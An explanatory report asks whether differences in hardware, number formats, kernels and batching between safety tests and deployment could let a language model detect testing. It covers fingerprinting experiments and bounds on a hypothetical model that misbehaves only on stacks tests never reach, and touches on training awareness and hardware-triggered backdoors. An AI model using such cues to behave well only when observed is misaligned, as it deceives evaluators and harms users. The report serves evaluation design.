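# Whether AI safety evaluations run on the same hardware and software as deployment

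## How a model is served, and why different machines give different numbers

A large language model is a fixed set of numbers, its weights, plus a procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Before releasing a model, its developer runs safety tests, sometimes with outside evaluators, to check, for instance, whether it helps with dangerous requests or deceives the people it works for. The results are supposed to hold when the public later uses the same model.

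A model may run on different machines in testing and deployment, even if its weights are identical. The chips, number formats and software that turn a prompt into a reply form the serving stack, and the same weights produce slightly different numbers on different stacks. If tests run on one stack and the public version runs on another, those differences could in principle let a model distinguish testing from deployment. This would add to what researchers call evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, whether or not its replies mention it.

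### One prompt, from request to reply

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Did England lose a game in the 1966 World Cup?" A large provider runs many copies of its model, and routing software sends the question to one of them. That copy runs on accelerators, which are chips built for neural-network arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A big model does not fit on one chip, so several chips split the work and combine their partial results.

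On the chosen machine, software called an inference engine schedules requests and runs the model. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. The engine splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts it in a batch with other users' requests, because an accelerator handles many requests together far more efficiently than one at a time. The batch size keeps changing as requests join and leave.

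The model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. The engine caches intermediate results so that it does not have to recompute them. It may split a very long prompt into chunks, and it may reuse cached results if it has already processed the same opening text. The model then generates its reply one token at a time, a stage called decoding, with each new token added to the input for the next.

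At each decoding step, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. When the temperature setting is zero, the engine always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). At higher temperatures, it picks a token at random according to the probabilities.

Nearly all the computation in these steps is matrix multiplication, which consists of very long sums of products. A kernel is the low-level program that runs one such operation on an accelerator. On NVIDIA hardware, the kernels for matrix multiplication often come from cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, has several alternative kernels, including FlashAttention and FlashInfer.

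### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most of these numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The choice of format is called precision. Single precision uses 32 bits per number. Bfloat16, a common format for running language models, uses 16 bits and keeps only eight significant binary digits (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025, *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*). Because the number of digits is fixed, the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart, so the format cannot store 257 exactly.

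Two machines can get different totals for 256, 1 and 1 if they add them in different orders. In (256 + 1) + 1, the first sum is 257, which the format can't represent. It is halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. The same happens when the second 1 is added, so the total is 256. In 256 + (1 + 1), the two 1s are added first, and the total is 258. Neither machine has made a mistake.

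Real kernels keep the running sum in single precision and round to 16 bits only at the end, which pushes the disagreement into later digits without removing it. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision. It uses two 100-by-100 matrices, one filled with 0.02 and the other with 0.005, and sums the 10,000 products of their matching entries (the trace of AᵀB). The exact answer is 1. An NVIDIA A100 returned 0.9999999403953552, and its successor, the H100, returned 0.9999990463256836. The A100's answer is the closest single-precision number below 1, and the H100's is sixteen steps below 1.

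Other neural networks also give different numbers on different machines. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme ran image-recognition networks on 75 combinations of hardware and got up to 26 different outputs for the same network and the same picture. The label the network gave the picture seldom changed, so ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed these differences.

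### What changes the order or the rounding

The differences start with the chip. NVIDIA's GPUs multiply matrices in special circuits called tensor cores, which add several products at once and round the total. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the V100 adds four products at a time and the A100 adds eight. No common standard governs how such circuits round or how many extra digits they keep during the calculation, and software cannot change the order of operations inside them. Other circuits compute exponentials and square roots, using approximations specific to each chip design.

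However, the pattern is specific to the GPU model rather than the individual card. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, rented A100s from two cloud hosts and got outputs identical to the last bit.

Above the level of the tensor core, the kernel determines the order of addition. It cuts the matrices into tiles, assigns part of the sum to each group of threads and then combines the partial sums. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) identifies which of a kernel's settings affect the result. The result depends on how the kernel divides values among threads and where it splits a long sum in two, but not on how early it fetches data from memory. Engineers usually let an automatic tuner try many settings and keep the fastest, so they also choose the arithmetic without meaning to.

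A software update can have the same effect. When Cankaya compared versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, on A100s, the model's internal values differed by 1 to 5 percent. The values did not change between versions 12.8 and 12.9.

How much these differences matter depends on numerical precision. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems under twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They used greedy decoding, which in theory should produce matching replies. The replies diverged at some point on over 90 percent of the problems in bfloat16, but on only 2.2 percent in single precision. Providers may also lower the precision further by storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits to save memory, which changes the weights themselves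 as well as the sums.

Batch size is the least obvious cause, and the only one here that changes from minute to minute while the hardware and software stay the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines, describes the mechanism. When few requests are waiting, a kernel splits each long sum across processor cores that would otherwise be idle. When many are waiting, each core can do a whole sum by itself, so the order of addition depends on how busy the server is.

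The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The unpredictable order in which parallel threads finish seems to explain little of the variation in ordinary language-model inference, though it is an older explanation that Yuan and colleagues also give. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a busy parallel chip and got the same bits every time. In Cankaya's tests, reruns also matched exactly when hardware, software, precision and batch size were held fixed, except with certain kernels for integer-format weights. Results depended on how many other users were in the batch, but not on what they had written. During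 prefill, even the number of users made no difference for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

Caching can also change the order of addition, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) notes for the SGLang engine. In Thinking Machines' example, an attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, so a text of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in the cache and the kernel handles them separately from the 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, so it divides the sum differently. Engineers can write kernels whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, but these are usually somewhat slower.

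Cankaya roughly ranks these causes by size, with number format first, then the attention kernel, then the model of chip, and batch size among the smaller effects. The ranking comes only from experiments on NVIDIA chips. If it holds generally, two stacks on the same GPU could give numbers further apart than two stacks on different GPUs, so using the same hardware would be a weak guarantee that the numbers match.

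### How a rounding error becomes a different word

Most of these deviations have no visible effect. When a model chooses between two tokens whose logits differ by d, softmax gives the first token a probability of p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), and a small change in d changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. If d increases by 0.04, a token at 50 percent moves to 51 percent, while a token at 99 percent moves to 99.04 percent.

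Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this variation on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei Ascend chip. The logits varied about equally across the whole range, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. The amount of variation was almost the same on all four chips, so it would be a poor way to identify the chip; any clue would have to come from the particular values. Fu and colleagues saw more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues saw more with smaller ones. Fu's team measured the effect of random neighbours in the batch and Yuan's measured the effect of using different numbers of GPUs, and it remains unclear which way batch size affects variation.

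A change of configuration can flip a model's choice of next word only when the top two candidates are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues found a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent under one configuration, but gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent under another. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, therefore chose "know" under the first and "have" under the second.

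The World Cup question is another case, from Wimbauer and colleagues' tests of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Inference engine | Attention kernel | GPU | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 37.75% | 62.24% |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 49.99% | 49.99% |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 56.22% | 43.78% |

These swings are probably so large because bfloat16 rounds coarsely. The percentages correspond to gaps between the logits for "yes" and "no" of −0.5, 0 and 0.25, and in Yuan and colleagues' example the gaps are 0.125 and 0. Bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so these gaps are consistent with logits that can only change in steps of that size. Near a tie, one step changes the probability by about three percentage points. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the chip, because the first two rows differ in attention kernel as well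 as GPU, and the last two ran on the same GPU model.

Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the replies can diverge widely. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a reasoning model tested by Yuan and colleagues had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve bfloat16 configurations. The variation vanished in single precision. Each problem is worth more than three points on a test this short, and the models in the study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact figure is weak evidence about the largest systems.

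### The three places where a model runs

A model runs on a serving stack in at least three settings, one of which is training. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. The developer's software then adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Usually a fast engine generates the rollouts, and a separate engine recomputes the probability of each token in order to update the weights.

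The two engines produce different numbers. In a Thinking Machines experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for the mismatch, but training ran smoothly when the engines matched bit for bit. This is evidence that small numerical differences can disrupt the mathematics of training, but not that the model noticed them.

Safety tests are another setting. A developer may run them on research machines, on a private copy of the production system, or through the production endpoint (the interface and machines that handle real users' requests). Outside evaluators may have access to that endpoint or to something built for them. The last setting is public service, where the load changes and the mix of chips depends on what the provider has available that day. The experiments above show that stacks can differ, but not whether the stacks behind safety tests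 and public service actually do. Developers have published little about this.

Engineers find these discrepancies by running the same prompt on two machines and comparing the results. A model answering a prompt runs on only one of them, so it has no second result to compare. We therefore need to ask whether safety tests and deployment differ in a way that a model could detect from a single run, and whether such a difference would matter.

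## When a hardware difference could tell a model that it is being tested

The hardware a model runs on could help it tell whether it is being tested, but only if that hardware is more common in testing than in deployment, or the other way round. The model would also need to be able to tell one kind of hardware from another and know which kind is more common in each setting.

The derivations below use elementary probability to work out how much this could matter. They are textbook reasoning, not published findings about hardware. The fleet of machines in them is invented, although some providers serve one model from several kinds of chip.

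### How much the stack gives away

The hardware and software stack that handles a request carries no information about whether the request is a test if testing and deployment use each stack for the same share of requests. Both can use several kinds of chip. If 30 percent of test runs and 30 percent of real requests go to TPUs, and the other shares match too, then running on a TPU doesn't change the odds that a request is a test. The shares also have to match for each kind of prompt. If chemistry questions ran on GPUs in testing and on TPUs in deployment, the stack would reveal whether a chemistry question was a test, even if the overall shares matched.

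Now suppose that all tests run on GPUs, while 50 percent of real requests run on GPUs, 30 percent on TPUs and 20 percent on Trainium, and that tests and real requests are equally common. Out of 2,000 requests, 1,000 are tests, all on GPUs, and 1,000 are real, with 500 of them on GPUs. The probability that a model on a GPU is being tested is therefore 1,000/1,500, or 2/3. On a TPU or a Trainium chip, the probability is zero.

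Information theory measures the size of this clue in bits. Without the clue, the uncertainty about E is one bit, as with a fair coin toss. Three quarters of all requests run on GPUs, where odds of two to one leave 0.918 bits of uncertainty, and the remaining quarter leave none. The average uncertainty is then 0.75 × 0.918, or 0.69 bits, so knowing the stack reduces the uncertainty by about 0.31 bits.

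Even odds are probably far from reality, since a popular service handles many real requests. If only one request in 1,000 is a test, a GPU raises the probability of a test from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and the stack supplies only about 0.001 bits. The main worry is that a TPU still reveals deployment, whatever the prior odds. A cautious model that misbehaved only when it could rule out a test would do so on TPUs, and the tests would miss it. A less cautious model that behaved well only when a test was more likely than not would also misbehave on GPUs, where the tests would catch it.

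### How far behaviour could diverge

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If stack i gets a share pᵢ of test runs and qᵢ of deployment, the distance is d = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|. In the example, d = ½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5. The event with the largest difference is "the chip is not a GPU", which never happens in tests and happens half the time in deployment.

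This distance limits how misleading the tests can be. Let bᵢ be the chance that the model misbehaves on stack i. If the stack is the only cue, bᵢ is the same in tests and deployment, so the rate of misbehaviour is Σ pᵢbᵢ in tests and Σ qᵢbᵢ in deployment. The gap is largest, and equals d, when the model always misbehaves on the stacks that deployment uses more than tests do and never on the others. In the example, a model that never misbehaves in tests could misbehave in at most 50 percent of its deployment. If only 5 percent of prompts offer an opportunity to misbehave, the limit shrinks in proportion, to 2.5 percentage points.

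| | Half of requests are tests | One in 1,000 is a test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a test, given a GPU | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| Probability of a test, given a TPU or Trainium | 0% | 0% |
| Information from the stack | 0.31 bits | 0.001 bits |
| Total variation distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The closest published argument is about cues in general and does not discuss hardware. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A model's actions therefore cannot carry more information than its observations about whether it is being evaluated or deployed. The paper derives from this that expected harm in evaluation and in deployment can differ by at most B√(2I), where B is the greatest possible harm and I is the amount of that information in everything the model observes.

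The ceiling is guaranteed only if a request is equally likely to be a test or deployment. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this assumption, but the theorem in *Side Channel* omits it. With even odds, the fleet example gives a ceiling of 0.66 (after converting bits to nats, which the formula uses), above the true maximum of 0.5. If only one request in 1,000 is a test, the formula gives about 0.04, although the model could still misbehave in half of its deployment requests and none of its tests. The number of bits can be tiny just because tests are rare, so a developer who wants to know how badly a difference between the stacks could mislead an evaluation should calculate the distance instead.

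The stack is rarely the only cue. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal values. If routing ignores the content of prompts, the combined distance is at most the sum of the text and stack distances, so a text distance of 0.3 and a stack distance of 0.5 would allow a gap of up to 0.8. Matching the hardware would not reduce the text distance of 0.3.

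Long tasks could make the stack cue stronger. If the router chose a chip independently for each of five requests, the chance of getting five GPUs in a row in deployment would be only 3 percent, and the distance would rise to 0.97. But to use this cue, the model would need some trace of the earlier machines, and if each new machine recomputes the conversation from its text, only the text carries over.

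### A platform that tests never reach

Suppose the developer moves 1 percent of the tests to TPUs and 1 percent to Trainium. The distance barely changes, from 0.5 to 0.48, but the tests can now catch a model that misbehaves only on TPUs. Before the change, such a model would have passed even a million test runs. If it misbehaves on every TPU request, it would now fail about ten runs in 1,000.

Santos-Grueiro proves a general version of this in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If two hypotheses about a model agree on everything the evaluator observes and differ elsewhere, they predict identical test results, so no amount of such testing can separate them. The hypotheses need to agree only for signals that occur during tests, so they can differ in how the model behaves on a stack that is never used in testing.

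Too little testing on a platform is easier to fix. The evaluator can add runs, or measure the failure rate on each stack and weight it by that stack's share of deployment. If the failure rate is 5 percent on TPUs and zero elsewhere, and TPUs make up 30 percent of deployment as in the example fleet, the estimated overall rate is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 percent. The evaluator can't calculate this estimate without any TPU runs.

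Suppose a fault occurs at rate r on a stack that gets a share s of the test runs. Each run then shows the fault with probability sr, and the probability that it appears in none of n independent runs is (1 − sr)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, n must be about 3/(sr). If r = 0.05, that is about 300 runs when s = 0.2 and 6,000 when s = 0.01, and the number grows without limit as s approaches zero. An evaluator who can choose the stack, instead of leaving it to the router, needs only about 60 runs.

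The formula assumes that the test prompts can trigger the fault and that the evaluator recognises it. It applies only to seeing the fault once, which does not show that the stack caused it. If the fault occurs on 4 percent of runs on one stack and 5 percent on another, a standard statistical test needs roughly 6,700 runs on each stack to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

### Whether a model could read its own stack

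All of this assumes the worst case, a model that identifies its stack perfectly and acts on it. In practice, a model's behaviour will depend on its stack only if four conditions hold. The stacks must differ from each other by more than each one varies internally. The difference must reach the model's internal state in a form it can use. Training must have given the model a reason to use it. And the difference must correlate with whether the request is a test.

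Ordinary variation within a stack can alter a model's activations, the internal values it computes for each token, about as much as a change of number format does. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) compared activations across batch sizes, which vary with the number of other users, and across number formats. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model running on one GPU, changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved the activations by a median of 0.49 percent of their length. Switching from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 moved them by 0.44 percent. These figures come from only one model, and the gap between them is small. Two 8-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern, but their 32-bit runs needed a different GPU, which makes the comparison less reliable.

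The batch-size deviations had no consistent direction either. In all 224 comparisons outside the 32-bit format, the activations differed by about the same amount between batches of 4 and 8 requests, 8 and 16, and 4 and 16, as if each batch size added independent random noise. If the activations had drifted steadily as batches grew, the difference between 4 and 16 would have been about the sum of the other two. The noise also grew little from layer to layer. However, Khatri did not isolate the effect of changing the GPU, which matters most for telling chips apart.

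A small difference can still be detectable if it is consistent. Suppose a stack shifted each of 4,096 activations by a tenth of the normal noise, and the noise in each was independent. A detector that added them up with the right signs would see an unmistakable shift of 6.4 standard deviations, but only if the shift followed the same pattern on every prompt. Some consistent patterns exist, since Wimbauer and colleagues could often identify the stack from a model's replies even at a batch size absent from their classifier's training data. But their method pools replies to many prompts, which a model answering a single question cannot do.

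The difference reaches the model's internal state in a trivial sense, because the activations are among the numbers that change. It is less clear whether later layers can use the change. Khatri also tested probes, small classifiers that detect a property such as "this message is spam" from the activations. When the text was the same, a change of batch size or format altered only 0.076 percent of the probes' outputs. During generation, when the two runs had produced different words, it altered 12.9 percent. Rounding thus affected the probes mainly by changing the text. The model can see a changed word, but the word is weak evidence of which stack is running, because a single stack can produce either wording, as in the Feynman example. However, these probes were trained to detect sentiment and spam, and one trained to recognise the stack might do better.

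There is more direct evidence that models can notice disturbances in their own activations. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of them. They either set a random fraction of the values to zero and scaled up the rest (dropout), or added random noise. When asked which sentence had been disturbed, every model reached around 80 percent accuracy or better once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100 percent. The models could still answer simple questions about the sentences, so the disturbance had not simply biased them toward choosing the affected one.

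But every model also had a lower limit, and rounding probably falls below most of them. For dropout, the limits ranged from 1.2 percent of values in Qwen3.8-27B to 36 percent in Seed-OSS-36B. Dropping a fraction p of a vector's values moves it by about √(p/(1−p)) of its length, so dropping even 1.2 percent moves it by about 11 percent, roughly ten to twenty times the bfloat16 noise that Khatri measured. The comparison is rough, because Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the output of each layer's components, while Khatri measured the running total that those outputs feed into. The limits for added noise, which went down to a standard deviation of 0.001 in one Mistral model, are absolute, and expressing them as a fraction of a vector's length would require the typical size of that model's activations. Fornasiere and colleagues didn't test rounding to lower precision, which they name as future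 work.

### Whether training would give it a reason

Being able to detect a stack doesn't give a model any reason to behave differently on it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the reply, so if a good answer gets the same score on an A100 and an H100, identifying the chip doesn't increase the reward. Rounding that changes from minute to minute also adds noise, so training should, if anything, favour models that ignore it.

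Such a mechanism is even harder to learn when one engine generates attempts and another updates the weights. Suppose part of the network responded to the first engine's rounding and this led to a high-scoring reply. That part might not activate on the second engine, in which case the update would do little or nothing to reinforce it. This reasoning is also simple and untested, but it suggests that ordinary training would be unlikely to produce a stack detector by accident.

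However, training also runs on particular hardware and software, which leave marks in the weights. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tracks the disagreement between two engines token by token on the same Qwen3-8B weights. Some of this disagreement comes from the code. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that two engines can convert numbers to a lower precision at different points in the calculation, and these points are fixed for each engine. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the numerical discrepancy also stays roughly the same size throughout training. A steady discrepancy is easier to learn than one that keeps changing, though its pattern could still change while its size stays the same.

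*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one consequence of the mismatch as a "deployment gap". The weights that score best under the training engine's probabilities may not score best on the engine that serves the public. The paper proposes using FP16, a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision than bfloat16, which brings the two engines much closer together.

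This shows that weights can suit one stack better than another, which is a much weaker finding than a model behaving well on one stack and badly on another. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes incidental dependence on a cue, where a model is merely fragile, from strategic dependence, where it uses the cue to pursue different aims in different settings. The deployment gap is incidental. It could make a model slightly worse at mathematics on unfamiliar machines and could perhaps weaken a borderline refusal, but it does not favour concealment.

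Training would produce strategic dependence only if it rewarded good conduct on some stacks and not on others. That could happen if a developer scored safety exercises strictly on one cluster and coding exercises carelessly on another. Even then, the prompts would differ far more obviously than the rounding, so the model could much more easily learn from the text when good conduct is rewarded. The concern is more serious if the model can distinguish the two cases by the hardware but not by the text.

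A model could also have a reason to detect training without such a reward. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a model trained with dropout, which developers switch off in deployment, would have a direct incentive to tell training from deployment, an ability they call "training awareness". If the model gave the answer it considered best instead of the expected one, its weights would change in a way it didn't want during training, but not in deployment. The same argument could apply to any reliable sign of the training stack, but it assumes that the model already has preferences it wants to protect. Many recent language models also use little or no dropout.

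*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) shows that someone can deliberately alter a model so that it gives different answers on different hardware. Stack-dependent behaviour is therefore possible in principle, but this result is not evidence that ordinary training produces it.

### Whether the difference would track testing

A model that could recognise a TPU would still need to associate TPUs with deployment. Developers do not normally train models on examples labelled "test hardware" and "public hardware", so the model would have to infer the connection, perhaps from engineering articles in its training data, and then match what it had read to a pattern in its own activations.

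There is a little evidence that models can make that kind of match. Fornasiere and colleagues asked their models to name the disturbance as well as locate it. Without any examples, two of the eight models, both Qwen, named both dropout and noise more accurately as the disturbances grew stronger. When the labels were "masking" and "jitter", one of these models named added noise correctly in up to 86.7 percent of trials. None of the 50 pairs of unrelated labels produced the same pattern. However, the disturbances were much cruder than a change of chip, and the models had only two answers to choose from.

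The weights stay fixed after release, but engineers keep changing the software around them, and an update can shift the model's internal values, as Cankaya's comparison of CUDA versions showed. A signature learned during training may therefore disappear. Updates can also create an unplanned difference between testing and deployment. The public may use a model for a year after its pre-release tests, and even if the test and deployment stacks match on release day, each update can widen the difference unless someone repeats the tests.

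### Speed and delay

Different machines also run at different speeds, but a model cannot directly detect how long its computation takes. A forward pass, the calculation that produces one token, takes in only the weights and the tokens so far. The same arithmetic would give the same result whether it took a second or an hour, so information about speed has to reach the model another way.

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) divides a model's existence into standby, when it waits for input and computes nothing, and active generation. On standby, it cannot track time. During generation, it could at best estimate the elapsed time by counting its own tokens and assuming a speed. That estimate cannot help it identify the hardware, because a 600-token reply gives the same estimate on a fast chip as on a slow one.

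A model can therefore detect delay only if something outside the forward pass reports it, such as a timestamp in a message or a tool that reads a clock. *ChronoState* (2026) likewise treats elapsed time as a variable that the surrounding system has to provide. An agent with a clock could check it before and after writing 600 tokens and, if ten seconds had passed, calculate a speed of 60 tokens per second. That speed would be an ambiguous clue to the hardware, since a fast machine under heavy load may be no quicker than a slow one that is idle. Current models may also make little use of such information. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether agents' decisions to call a tool again matched human judgements about how much time had passed. Stating the elapsed time in the prompt made no difference for most models and improved the match by at most 4 percent for the rest.

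Heavy load leaves a trace in a model's computation even when the model has no clock, because it makes batches larger and so changes the rounding. Any other timing cue has to reach the model as input. Evaluators can find a timestamp or tool result in the transcript and remove it or make it match deployment, but they cannot do this for a difference in the last digits of an activation.

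## Experiments that identify hardware and software from a model's output

Rounding differences follow patterns that an outside observer can use to work out what hardware and software a model is running on. Three groups of researchers have shown this since 2021, first with image networks and then with language models. They were mostly interested in provider honesty and security. A customer who pays for an H100 may want to check that the provider uses one, and an attacker who knows a service's inference engine can look up that engine's known security holes. None of the three groups asked whether a model could identify its own hardware and software, which is a much harder task and the one that matters for safety tests.

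### Image networks

*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) describes early work by Schlögl's group. In 2021, the group looked for pictures almost exactly on the border between two labels, so that one processor might label a picture "cat" and another "dog". The group could tell four processor models apart this way, although the stage that ran on a remote machine succeeded only about 28 percent of the time.

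Schlögl and colleagues compared 75 platforms in 2023 and found at most 26 different outputs for one picture, so the output could not identify every machine. On the 64 platforms without a GPU, the output never changed between runs, but many platforms gave the same output as others. Their output depended mainly on how many numbers the processor can handle in one instruction. Nine families of Intel and AMD processors produced five different outputs with two cores but only three with 16 or more, because each core then had too little work to use its widest instructions.

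No two of the 11 GPU platforms gave the same output, which should make them easier to identify, but 39 of the 99 GPU outputs were not repeatable. The software timed several methods of doing the network's main calculation once, at the start, and kept the fastest, so a momentary delay could change which method it used. One P100 GPU gave four different outputs in 33 runs. A hardware fingerprint has to differ between machines and stay the same on each one, and the outputs of these GPUs often varied on the same machine.

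Language models seem to be more repeatable, as Cankaya's reruns showed. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, a LessWrong post about tests on dozens of setups, also covers a checker that can only repeat the calculation on a different kind of chip. The checker could still detect a different attention algorithm or weight compression method, but differences between the chips hid subtler changes in the order of addition, such as those from batching.

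### Reading the probabilities

Zhang and colleagues extended fingerprinting to language models. They asked each model for random words, which makes many words about equally likely, and recorded the scores of the 256 most likely tokens at each position. They split each score into the three parts of a floating-point number (sign, exponent and fraction) and trained a classifier on these parts. The classifier therefore had access to small numerical differences that would not visibly change most replies.

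In the paper's "white-box" setting, the tester knows which model is running and can run a copy on each candidate stack to collect examples. In the "black-box" setting, the tester doesn't have the model and must train the classifier on other models. Neither setting involves looking inside the model while it runs, and the language-model tests used only output probabilities in both.

With white-box access, the classifier identified the right combination of GPU model, number format and attention kernel 83.9 percent of the time, against 5.6 percent for guessing. There were 18 combinations, from three GPU models, two number formats and three kernels. The classifier made no mistakes on bfloat16 runs, but it was right only 64 to 74 percent of the time on runs in FP16, the more precise 16-bit format, probably because finer rounding leaves smaller differences.

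Zhang and colleagues then served a model with SGLang on rented GPUs, which is closer to how a real provider works. Their classifier distinguished 16 combinations of GPU and software settings with 99.1 percent accuracy. A new classifier, trained on the same data labelled only by GPU (A40 or L40), was right 98.5 percent of the time. It could therefore recognise the chip under several software settings, although all of those settings had appeared in its training data.

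Another white-box test distinguished between an NVIDIA H100, an AMD MI300X and Amazon's Inferentia with 96.4 percent accuracy. Each chip ran its own vendor's software, so the test can't separate the effects of the chip and the software. But a developer who deployed a model on several vendors' chips would also change both at once, so the combined effect is the relevant one for comparing safety evaluations with deployment.

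The black-box results were much weaker. For language models, Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish only four number formats, not GPUs. Accuracy ranged from 22.7 percent for Phi-3.5-mini, which had no close relative among the training models, to 60.3 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B, which had two smaller Qwen models among them. Guessing would give 25 percent. There were only four tests, but they suggest that the same stack affects different models' outputs differently. If so, a model could learn to recognise its hardware only from experience of the pattern its own weights produce, not just by reading about how other models' numbers vary.

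In tests on image networks, Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish two NVIDIA GPUs of the same generation, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, or different versions of CUDA on one GPU. They also found that the examples and the test had to use the same batch size, so a tester would need separate examples for each common batch size.

The method works only with services that return their models' probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to language models, returned them on request.

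### Identifying a stack from text alone

Wimbauer and colleagues showed in May 2026 that a model's output text can be enough to identify the hardware and software that produced it. They built 30 systems from four inference engines (vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and LMDeploy), six attention backends (the software that supplies the attention kernel) and three NVIDIA GPUs (the H100, A100 and L4). There were 30 systems rather than 72 because not every engine works with every backend. On each system they ran three small open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, all in bfloat16.

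They used four kinds of prompt, each aimed at a different stage of the computation:

| Task | Prompts | Stage it exercises | How the reply is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a rare string of characters from a passage | 1,700 | Decoding | Whether the string appears |
| Answer a yes/no question | 5,000 | Prefill | Whether the reply starts with "yes" |
| Find a number in a long text | 150 | Prefill in chunks | Whether the number appears |
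| Repeat a sentence or word 100 times | 100 | Reuse of cached results | Number of repetitions |

The tasks make small deviations visible. When a model writes a rare string, many unlikely tokens have similar scores, so a slight change in the scores can make it write the wrong one. If the model does not reason first, a yes/no answer needs only one decoding step, so any difference must come from prefill. The World Cup question is one of these prompts.

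Wimbauer and colleagues converted each reply to a number between 0 and 1 and gave the list of numbers to a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained separate forests to identify the engine, the attention backend and the GPU.

At temperature zero, all three classifiers were right every time. The test was easy in that each system gave the same replies whenever it received the same prompts in the same batch position, and the training data included all 30 systems, so the classifier only had to look up the matching pattern. The result shows that the systems were distinguishable and repeatable, but not that the classifier could recognise a system under new conditions.

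As few as 113 prompts were enough to identify the hardware and software. About ten could reliably identify the engine, but the attention backend and the GPU took close to 100. In principle, five well-chosen yes/no questions could distinguish 32 systems, so the need for over 100 prompts suggests that a typical reply contains very little information about the chip.

Random sampling made identification harder, even though the researchers collected 768 replies to each prompt for training and 50 for each identification. The table gives average accuracy for the three models. The last column shows accuracy when the classifier was trained at one non-zero temperature and tested at another.

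| Component | Guessing | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.6 | Temp. 0.9 | Different temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% | 38–49% |
| Attention backend | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% | 30–38% |
| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% | 34–42% |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. At temperature 0.6, the classifier identified the GPU 77 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, but only about half the time for the other two models.

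When the temperatures differed, GPU identification fell almost to chance. The attention result is also weaker than it looks, because the backends were not equally common. FlashInfer ran in 9 of the 30 systems, so always guessing FlashInfer would be right 30 percent of the time, rather than the 17 percent expected if the backends were equally common. The engine remained easier to recognise than the GPU or the attention backend.

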